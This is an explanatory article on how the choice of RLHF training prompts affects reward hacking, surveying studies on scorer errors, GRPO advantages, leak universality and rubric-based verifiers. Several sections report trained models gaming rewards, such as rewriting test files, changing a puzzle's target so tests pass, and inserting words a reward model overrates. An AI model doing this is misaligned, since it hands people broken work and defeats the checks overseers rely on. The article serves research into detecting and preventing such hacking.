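# Choosing training prompts for RLHF to limit reward hacking

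## How RLHF uses prompts, and what reward hacking is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a model that continued text but often didn't do what its users wanted, to produce InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

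People cannot read and rate every answer a model gives during training, so a scoring system does it for them. The scoring system makes mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit those mistakes to earn high scores, which is known as reward hacking. Much of the work on the problem goes into building better scorers. Another way to limit reward hacking is to change the prompts (the questions and instructions that the model answers during training), since a scorer is more accurate on some prompts than on others.

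### One prompt in a training step

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse. The language model being trained, usually called the policy, has normally already learnt to imitate answers that people wrote. It samples several stories, called rollouts, and a scorer gives each one a number, the training reward. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each story scored than expected for this prompt (its advantage) and adjusts the policy so that stories with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. At this stage the policy learns only from its own stories and their scores, without an example of a good story to imitate.

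In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained for 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. A run of that length could use at most 6,400 different prompts, a little over half of the 12,414 in their creative-writing set.

In reinforcement learning terms, prompts are the starting states, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the prompt distribution this way. The choice of prompts therefore determines which situations the policy is trained on.

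This prompt set is separate from the preference data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired labelers to rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained the scorer on those rankings. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Filtering the preference data changes the scorer, while filtering the training prompts changes only which of the scorer's errors the policy can encounter. Because nobody has to label the training prompts, they are easy to collect, but this also means nobody has checked whether the scorer is reliable on any particular one.

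### Kinds of scorer

The classic scorer is a reward model, itself a language model with an output layer that produces a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

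where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. Only differences within a prompt enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer on one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another do not strictly show that the policy did better on the first.

Reward models are also wrong fairly often. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. This accuracy is unsurprising, because the labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, but it leaves plenty of room for exploitable errors.

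A generative judge is a language model that reads an answer and assesses it, often against a reference answer. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at ByteDance that gives scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the policy's answer is as good as the reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct solution. Other tasks have no such solution, so a Bradley-Terry model picks the reference from several answers generated by the policy before RL training. Any mistakes in that choice carry over into the judge's scores.

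A verifier checks an answer against a known solution or runs tests on it, for example by executing code in a sandbox. In ByteDance's system, Shen and colleagues found verifiers the most resistant to hacking, followed by the judge when it was given a correct solution, and then the judge without one.

Training on a verifier alone is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is not strictly RLHF, because no human preference enters the reward, and it works only where a program can check the answer. According to Baldo and colleagues, it has become the standard method for mathematics and code. Evidence from it bears on RLHF because the training loop is the same and a verifier is still an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that checks only the final answer will accept a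 lucky guess with invented reasoning. Hacking is also easier to measure on checkable tasks, since a researcher can run a stricter check alongside the one used for training.

The transfer from verifiers to reward models has limits. A verifier usually returns 0 or 1, so one can count how often the policy succeeds on a prompt. A reward model returns a graded score with no natural line between success and failure, so a rule such as "keep the prompts that the policy solves half the time" has no direct counterpart.

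### From scores to updates

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a second model that estimates the reward to expect, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how far the outcome exceeded that estimate. For each token (a word or piece of a word), let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. PPO maximises the average of

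$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, then once a good token's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The company DeepSeek introduced it for mathematical reasoning and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later used it at larger scale for its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

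$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a verifier that returns 0 or 1 accepts four of a prompt's 16 rollouts, each accepted rollout has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts only one, that rollout gets about 3.9. If it accepts all or none, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. The calculation uses only the verifier's scores, so a false positive, meaning a bad answer that the verifier accepts, receives the same advantage as a correct one would.

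One drawback of dividing by the standard deviation, noted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that prompts get larger advantages when nearly all their answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Baldo and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division, so the lone accepted rollout would get 0.94, not much more than the 0.75 each accepted rollout would get if there were four. With reward models, whose graded scores almost never tie, the division gives full-size advantages even to 16 nearly identical answers, and these advantages may reflect little more than noise in the scores.

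Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without sampling new answers or fitting a separate reward model.

Most versions of PPO and GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie apart, and the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

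where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that the scorer saw answers resembling the starting model's during its own training and is least reliable far from them. The penalty has a price, since it also holds the policy back from better answers that happen to be unusual, an objection that Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, press.

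### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high training reward because of errors in the scorer, without doing the intended task. This can happen without any intent by the model, because the training update reinforces whatever scored well.

In chat and open-ended writing, hacks tend to be habits of style that the reward model happens to score highly. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model for short stories, almost every story it wrote at the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In their clinical counselling task, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single "Okay" does no harm, but a policy that has learnt to use the word to collect reward on any prompt is a problem.

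In coding tasks, a policy can hack the reward more directly. If it has access to the test files, it can rewrite a test so that it always passes, and the verifier then reports success for a program that does not work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models trained with verifiable rewards on LeetCode programming problems, which were harder than the study's other coding benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 14% from one model had passed by cheating, as had 10% from each of two others. The hack rate over all rollouts was lower, because these percentages count only passing solutions.

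### When the reward rises and quality falls

A few hacked answers need not spoil a training run, because average quality can go on improving around them. The larger worry is overoptimization, where the training reward keeps climbing while true quality peaks and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled pairs of answers, they trained smaller reward models on the labels, and they optimised policies against the small models while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

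$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Past that point, further training makes the answers worse by the gold standard, although the small reward model keeps scoring them higher. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a small one. The experiments all used one broad distribution of prompts, so they do not show how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would change with a different prompt set.

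The KL penalty did surprisingly little in these experiments. It acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, saw a clearer benefit when they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. This lowered the reward-model score but increased how often a separate judge preferred the policy's answers. The two results are compatible if the stronger penalty kept the policy from reaching the point where answer quality starts to fall before the run ended.

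More preference data raises the achievable gain slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on that gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If this formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%. The predicted curve fitted their experiments closely, but they enlarged the data sets by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together. They also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the law is untested on the kind of run described above.

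The rise and fall recurs in actual training. At ByteDance, Shen and colleagues saw test scores peak at around step 3,500 and then slip. In the most drastic case, Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with plain PPO for a single pass over the data. By the end, its answers had more than doubled in length and won only 0.37% of comparisons against the starting model's, while the reward-model score had kept rising.

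The damage was milder in the 2026 experiments by Baldo and colleagues. Their counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on an external benchmark and finished at 3.37, and their story-writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures of quality, but these were not part of the training reward, and without an independent check of this kind the runs would have looked like steady progress. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, but this did not stop the hacking.

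A scorer will therefore still have errors when training begins, and the person assembling the prompts has to work around them by deciding which prompts to include, how many to use, and what order to present them in.

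## Why the choice of prompts changes how much a model hacks

The prompts determine which of the scorer's errors a policy can encounter. They also affect how strongly training reinforces a hack once the policy has found one, which depends on how many correct answers earn reward on the same prompt and whether the scorer accepts the same behaviour on other prompts.

### Errors cluster on certain prompts

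In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how unevenly a scorer's errors are spread across prompts. The prompts were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per exercise. A wrong program sometimes passes all of these tests, so Zhang also used MBPP+, a separate project that generated roughly a hundred more for each exercise. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the new ones.

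Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and found false positives on 77 of the 250 exercises. The model then trained with GRPO on the original tests. On those 77 exercises, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of the rewarded false positives. These figures overstate the number of bad programs because some of the new tests are faulty and reject working code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged that about 48% were incorrect programs.

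Errors of this kind are persistent, meaning that the tests accept the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so the reward for it never averages out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared persistent errors with random ones by adding faults to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. Flipping some verdicts at random made training take longer, but it reached a similar level. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, training stalled or collapsed, depending on the word. Rewarding "Certainly" left the model's reasoning mostly intact, but rewarding "python" taught it to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

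Ambiguity can also make a prompt risky. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to look at an image and decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the reply and favoured refusals. Under this reward, a two-billion-parameter model had a hack rate of 42.6% with clear-cut prompts and 48.1% with ambiguous ones. For a model twice that size, the rates were 33.2% and 39.3%. A better reward, which compared the reply with a reference answer, lowered all the rates but left a gap of three to five percentage points between clear-cut and ambiguous prompts. The true gap is uncertain because another language model judged the results and may also have made more mistakes on the ambiguous cases. ByteDance's researchers came to a similar view of their own reward model after inspecting prompts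 with unusually high scores.

### Correct answers dilute a hack's reinforcement

Suppose a policy writes 16 rollouts on a programming prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward of 0 or 1. One rollout is a hack that earns 1, and the other 15 fail. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so under GRPO the hack has an advantage of about 3.87 and receives all the positive reinforcement on this prompt.

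Now suppose that eight of the other rollouts are correct. Nine rollouts earn 1, the mean rises to 0.56, and the hack's advantage falls to about 0.88. Each correct answer has the same advantage, so the hack receives a ninth of the positive reinforcement. In general, if the verifier accepts $k$ of $G$ rollouts, each accepted one has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

The exact numbers depend on the implementation. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which lowers the lone hack's advantage from 3.87 to 3.75. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that this is the largest advantage any rollout in a group of 16 can have. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this variant, the hack's advantage falls from 0.94 to 0.44 when the group also contains the eight correct answers. This drop is smaller than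 with the division, but the hack still receives a ninth of the reinforcement.

Correct answers weaken the reinforcement of a hack but don't penalise it, because the hack still has a positive advantage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the related point that expected reward depends only on the total share of answers accepted, not on how many of them are hacks. The accepted share and the proportion of hacks within it can rise together.

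Whether training on a prompt favours correct answers or hacks depends partly on which the policy gives more often at the start. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, derive this for a policy with separate parameters for each prompt. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of two accepted answers, and $V$ is the total probability of all accepted answers, then under plain gradient ascent the logarithm of $\pi_1/\pi_2$ changes in proportion to $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$. The ratio therefore shifts further towards the likelier answer until almost all the policy's answers are accepted ones. A prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time and hacks 2% of the time should tend towards correct answers, and one with the figures reversed should tend towards hacks. But with Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, a hack that starts out less likely can still overtake the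 correct answer.

Prompts where hacks are the only rewarded responses are fairly common. In Zhang's runs, which used groups of eight rollouts, the accepted programs were all false positives in 11.9% to 13.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, depending on the model family. On some exercises, every passing program in the initial sample had been a false positive. When a group of rollouts on these exercises had mixed rewards, it contained a correct program only 14.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% on exercises with no detected errors. Correct answers were thus scarcest on the prompts with the most errors, although this follows partly from how Zhang defined those prompts. Very hard prompts may have the same problem, a possibility examined in separate experiments on task difficulty.

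The dilution also affects where a stricter check is worth running. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows that, if each passing answer is equally likely to be a hack, checking a group removes less hack reinforcement per answer checked when more of the group's answers pass.

With a reward model the effect is less regular, because scores vary by degree. A story that exploits the reward model might score 4 while good stories on the same prompt score 3. The good stories raise the mean, which reduces the hack's advantage, but it stays larger than theirs.

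### How training on one prompt changes answers on others

The arithmetic above treats each prompt separately, but every prompt updates the same parameters. A policy that learns to cheat on one coding exercise may therefore cheat on the next, or may stop cheating on other prompts after losing reward for it on one. Li and colleagues studied this in a model small enough that they could calculate the effects exactly.

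They start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\eta$ as defined earlier. A verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward, so all accepted answers to a prompt gain by the same factor. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the policy ends up giving only accepted answers, and the two probabilities become 80% and 20%. Their ratio is still four to one. Li and colleagues therefore describe training at this optimum as a filter, which removes rejected answers and leaves the mix of accepted answers as it was.

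The hack fraction measures that mix as the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. In the example, it is 0.2 both before and after training, while the hack rate, which is measured over all rollouts, rises from 5% to 20%. Two researchers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether training had increased hacking in the same run.

Actual training takes gradient steps on shared parameters, often with little or no KL penalty, and it need not end at this optimum. Under exact gradient ascent, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ drifts according to a sum over all $N$ training prompts:

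$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x')\,A(x',y')\,K(x,y;\,x',y').$$

Here $A(x',y')$ is the advantage of answer $y'$, its reward minus the average reward on prompt $x'$. The kernel $K$ is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and it measures how much a step that makes $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. Training on $x'$ makes $y$ more likely when the answers that earn more reward on $x'$ are also the ones whose reinforcement carries over more to $y$, and less likely in the opposite case. One term in the sum is the effect of training on $x$ itself, and all the others would be zero if each prompt had its own parameters.

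As a simplified example, suppose a policy sometimes answers "97" on all 64 prompts, equally often on each, and half of its answers to every prompt pass. The answer "97" scores 0.5 above the mean on prompts where the verifier accepts it and 0.5 below where the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts it on 16 prompts and rejects it on 48, the rejections outweigh the acceptances, and training makes the answer rarer even on prompts where it earns reward. If the verifier instead accepts it on 48, the answer becomes more common across the set.

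Li and colleagues call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a leak, and the fraction of prompts that accept it its leak universality:

$$u(h)=\frac{\text{number of prompts on which the verifier accepts } h}{N}.$$

In the simplified case, a leak grows when its universality exceeds the policy's pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same leak can grow at first and shrink later. With real policies, each prompt's influence is proportional to how often the policy gives the wrong answer on it and how closely the prompt's gradients align with those of other prompts. A prompt on which "97" would be rejected does nothing to suppress that answer if the policy never gives it on that prompt.

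### The 64-prompt multiplication experiment

The experiment used 64 prompts, each a multiplication problem with two digits from 2 to 9. Answers were two-digit strings. There are only 100 of these, so Li and colleagues could compute the probability of every answer at every step instead of sampling. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. Universality ranged from 1/64, when each prompt had its own wrong string, to 1, when all the prompts shared the same one. The verifier had the same number of errors throughout.

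Li and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters as the policy. They first trained it on target answers that included a 3% share of the accepted wrong strings, so that it would sometimes produce them before reinforcement learning began. After this training, its accuracy was 0.441 and its hack fraction was 0.128. They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged the results over ten random seeds. When only one prompt accepted each wrong string, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy rose to 0.974. When all the prompts accepted the same string, the hack fraction rose to 0.160 and accuracy reached only 0.840.

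In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues varied both universality and the number of wrong strings accepted per prompt. Universality explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the odds between hacks and correct answers, and the verifier's false-positive rate explained 12%. They also found that the number of errors a verifier made was a poor predictor of harm. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers.

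To check whether shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained each copy on that prompt alone. Hacking no longer depended on universality, and even when the verifier accepted the same wrong string on every prompt, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959. Because the copies could not influence each other, the fall came from training on each prompt separately, which is consistent with correct answers outcompeting a hack that starts out rarer.

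In the main experiment, changing the prompts on which the verifier accepted a wrong string also changed the examples the policy had learnt from beforehand. Li and colleagues separated these two effects by using one fixed starting model, which gave the same wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and varying only the verifier. Training then suppressed the string even when the verifier accepted it on half the prompts. The prompts where the verifier rejected the string had a strong effect because the policy was already giving it there.

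Repeating the main experiment with 16 prompts instead of 64 gave similar results at equal universality, so the fraction of prompts that accepted a leak seemed to matter more than the number of prompts.

A KL penalty moved the results back towards the filter, which did not always improve them. With one accepting prompt per leak, a penalty coefficient of 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value, whereas training without the penalty would have lowered it. Accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

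Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a verifier that wrongly accepted one common string on all 64 prompts and a separate string on each prompt. One repair removed the common string and the other removed all the separate strings, so each eliminated 64 errors. At the learning rate they would normally choose, accuracy was 0.987 after removing the common string and 0.909 after removing the separate ones, a gap of 8 points. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap was 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55). The verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or above in every case, so nobody could have told from the training curve which repair had failed. Policies without shared parameters also showed a gap of 6 points, so sharing parameters explains most of the larger gap but perhaps none of the smaller one.

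With a universality of 1, the ten seeds finished with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56. Their median was 0.11, below the starting value, so the average of 0.160 is not good evidence that hacking increased. The direction of the drift also depended on the learning rate, as the following figures from Li and colleagues show.

| Training method | Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, leak accepted on one prompt | Change in hack fraction, leak accepted on all prompts |
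|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with 8 rollouts | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO with 8 rollouts | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO with 8 rollouts | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

In every row, hacking ended higher when all the prompts accepted the leak than when only one did, though it sometimes ended above its starting level and sometimes below. The model is tiny, its answers are two characters long, and it learnt its hacks from demonstrations instead of discovering them. In a language model, a common hack would be a way of cheating that works across prompts but is worded differently on each, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether their results extend to that.

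### Whether training inherits hacking or amplifies it

Some researchers think most of the hacks seen in reinforcement learning come from the starting model. The most careful evidence for this view is an experiment in which Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same exercises, one with the original tests and one with the MBPP+ tests, and repeated the comparison over five seeds. With the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before this training. On exercises held out of training, the two copies ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

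Zhang set the criteria for the main comparisons before collecting the data, and repeated the comparisons with two other model families. Runs of 800 steps in those families also showed no growth, though a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed in one family. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short.

In other experiments, training greatly increased hacking. *Countdown-Code* gave models a number puzzle and let them edit the file that tested their solutions. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, six did not learn to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six started this second round with a hack rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended above 96%, usually by rewriting the test, while Llama3.1-8B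 still hardly cheated.

The filter result cannot explain the rise to 96%. Honest solutions earned the same reward as cheating and were far more common at the start, so a filter would have left them in the majority. The hack can fairly be called "inherited" because it came from the earlier fine-tuning, but that does not explain how common it became.

Yao and colleagues argue more strongly that reinforcement learning creates failures. They found that hacks made up a larger share of the replies that earned a higher reward than the starting model's replies than of replies overall. Gains in reward therefore went disproportionately to hacks, but the starting model may still have occasionally produced the same failures, since comparing single replies could miss them.

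*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of hacking in coding runs did not by itself determine when hacking took over. The paper's simulator of such runs lets outcomes on one prompt change behaviour on others.

Li and colleagues suggest that leak universality could explain why the studies disagree. Zhang's false positives were specific to particular exercises, whereas rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. The trigger words used by Egashira and colleagues also worked on every prompt, and their effects were severe. But nobody had measured universality in Zhang's setting or in *Countdown-Code*. If the results of the multiplication experiment carried over to Zhang's setting, false positives should have declined at low universality and moderate learning rates, but Zhang mostly found them steady. The studies also differ in model size and in the kind of hack.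 Training may affect honest bugs differently from test editing for reasons unrelated to universality.

### Keeping prompts that reject a common hack

Li and colleagues changed the verifier and kept the prompts the same, so any advice on choosing prompts is an inference from their results. If the mechanism holds in larger models, training on prompts where the scorer rejects a common wrong answer can also suppress that answer on prompts where the scorer would accept it. A prompt set should then include some prompts on which the scorer catches a hack that it misses elsewhere.

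Whether the choice of prompts could discourage the policy from putting "galactic" in its short stories depends on where the reward model overrated the word. If it did so only on fantasy prompts and penalised the word on realistic ones, training on realistic prompts would discourage the habit across the whole set, as long as the policy also used the word in realistic stories. If it overrated the word on every story prompt, no selection of story prompts would help, and the developers would have to fix the reward model.

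Removing prompts for other reasons could also make hacking worse. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted "97" on 16 of 64 prompts (25%), and the answer died out when the pass rate was 50%. If a filter for length or topic happened to remove 40 of the 48 prompts on which the verifier rejected "97", the verifier would accept it on 16 of the remaining 24 (67%). The hack would then spread, even though the filter added no errors.

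Prompts that the policy usually solves should suppress a hack most effectively. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts on a prompt are correct, and one of the four failures is a hack that the verifier catches. Under GRPO, that hack has an advantage of about −1.73. If only one rollout is correct, the advantage is about −0.26. If none is correct, every rollout scores 0, so the hack's advantage is also 0 and the update does not discourage it.

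## Finding and removing prompts whose rewards cannot be trusted

The first step in building a prompt set is to audit the scorer on each prompt. The developer samples several answers from the policy and scores them with both the training scorer and a stricter check that would be too slow or expensive to run throughout training. If the training scorer often accepts answers that the stricter check rejects, the developer repairs the scorer for that prompt or leaves the prompt out. Zhang audited Python exercises in a similar way, rerunning programs on about a hundred extra tests.

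A small sample finds only the common errors. If 5% of the policy's answers to a prompt are hacks, there is a 44% chance that a sample of 16 answers contains none. With 64 answers, the chance falls to 4%. The policy also changes during training and may start to use hacks it almost never produced at first, so the audit is worth repeating on a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy).

### Checking a judge against a stronger panel

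Extra tests work for code, but a medical question has no tests to add. Developers often score answers to such questions with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. One criterion might be that the answer gives the maximum daily dose of a drug. A language model serving as the verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the training reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

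Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a policy exploits such a verifier. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

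Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. Let $C_t$ be the set of criteria, across all the graded prompts, that the training verifier accepts at checkpoint $t$ but rejected at the checkpoint before. Let $D_t$ be the criteria in $C_t$ that all three panel members reject at checkpoint $t$. With $w_c$ as the weight of criterion $c$ in its rubric,

$$\text{exploitation rate at } t=\frac{\sum_{c\in D_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in C_t} w_c}.$$

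Suppose the verifier newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them. The exploitation rate is then 40%. This measure is conservative because it requires unanimous rejection. If one panel member accepted one of those four criteria, the rate would fall to 30%.

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts per domain. They had also compared each verifier with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers.

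| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | False positives before training, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

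By the end of the medical run, the panel judged about two-thirds of the policy's new credits to be wrong, despite a seemingly adequate agreement of 83%. The two percentages have different denominators, since false positives are a share of all verdicts and the exploitation rate is a share of new credits only. An inconsistent verifier's mistakes are also concentrated among new credits, because a verdict that flips at random from "no" to "yes" counts as a new credit even if the answer is no better. The starting level of the exploitation rate is therefore hard to interpret. Its rise under the weak verifier is better evidence of hacking, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar rise when they repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

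Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the same reading. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at its last checkpoint. However, each configuration had only one training run, and the panel consists of language models that may miss some of the same problems as the verifiers.

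Mahmoud and colleagues used the exploitation rate to track whole runs and did not remove prompts with it. For a single prompt, too few criteria change between checkpoints to give a stable rate. A developer auditing prompts could instead sample several rollouts per prompt and calculate the share of accepted criteria that the panel rejects.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer implied but did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three groups made up nearly the same proportions of each model's errors. A developer could therefore look for and fix risky criteria before sampling answers,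 for example by splitting a criterion that requires both a dose and a warning into two.

A stronger judge that uses the same rubric cannot detect problems the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong verifier, models on the panel that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. An audit of rubric prompts therefore also needs some comparisons without the rubric.

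### Comparing the test reward with the true reward

In *Countdown-Code*, the stricter check is exact. Each prompt gives the policy several numbers, a target and two files. The policy has to write an arithmetic expression in the solution file, which also stores the numbers and the target. The test file then checks the expression. The policy can edit both files, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle.

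The test reward is 1 if the test file, as the policy left it, reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target and uses each of the original numbers exactly once. A rollout is a hack if it has a test reward of 1 and a true reward of 0:

$$\text{hack rate}=P(R_{\text{test}}=1,\ R_{\text{true}}=0).$$

The true reward has to come from the original problem because the policy may alter anything it can write to. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target in the solution file to a number it could reach. It never touched the test file, so restoring only the original test file before each check would have caught none of these hacks.

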